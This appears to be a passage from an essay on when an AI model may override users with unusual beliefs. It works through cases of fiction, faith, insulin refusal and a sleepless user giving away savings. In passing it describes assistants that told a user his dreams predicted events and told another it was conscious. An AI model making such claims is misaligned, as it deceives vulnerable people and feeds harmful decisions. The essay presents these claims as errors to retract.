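A novelist might use an assistant every day to write in the voice of a prophet who hears the moon. Under a graded policy, the assistant should at most ask occasionally whether a passage is for the book. Even if her sessions are flagged daily, the flags shouldn't add up to an intervention, because they all have the same innocent cause. With advance consent, she could label the project as fiction and ask not to be interrupted. That permission should apply only to the fiction, so if she asks whether she should stop taking her lithium because the moon told her to, the assistant should respond to that directly.

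An assistant should not step in just because a belief is strange. Suppose a man whose congregation of 40 people believes that their ancestors advise them in dreams asks for help interpreting one. The assistant can discuss what the dream means within his faith. If he asks whether dreams carry messages, it can say that it has no evidence they do. If it once told him that his dreams had predicted events, it should take that back.

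The case is harder if the man takes a dream as an instruction to stop using insulin. The assistant should tell him plainly that this could kill him and urge him to speak to a doctor before he misses a dose. If he thinks he will be safe, he is mistaken about a medical fact. If he understands the danger and accepts it for religious reasons, a soft paternalist would want someone competent to confirm that the choice is voluntary, and would then respect it. A hard paternalist might not respect it even then. When giving advance consent, he could name an elder to consult. The elder could say whether the instruction is normal in their faith, but not whether it is medically safe.

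The last user has slept about six hours in four nights. Tonight he plans to give his life savings to strangers who say they are building a home for conscious AIs, and last week the assistant told him that it was conscious. The assistant should withdraw that claim at once, decline to help with the transfer, and ask him to sleep and talk to someone he trusts before he sends anything. This case is close to Mill's bridge, because waiting two days would do him little harm if the gift reflects what he really wants, but he may never recover the money if it doesn't. Unlike Mill's official, the assistant can't hold him back, so he can still make the transfer himself.

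Whether the company may contact a user's sister depends largely on what he agreed to beforehand. If he had a manic episode two years ago and then wrote that his sister should be told if he showed his warning signs, sleeplessness and sudden generosity, the company can alert her even though he now objects. Without such a statement, a chat log is weak evidence for overriding him, even though the loss of his savings is grave, and I would be wrong to treat the log as a diagnosis.
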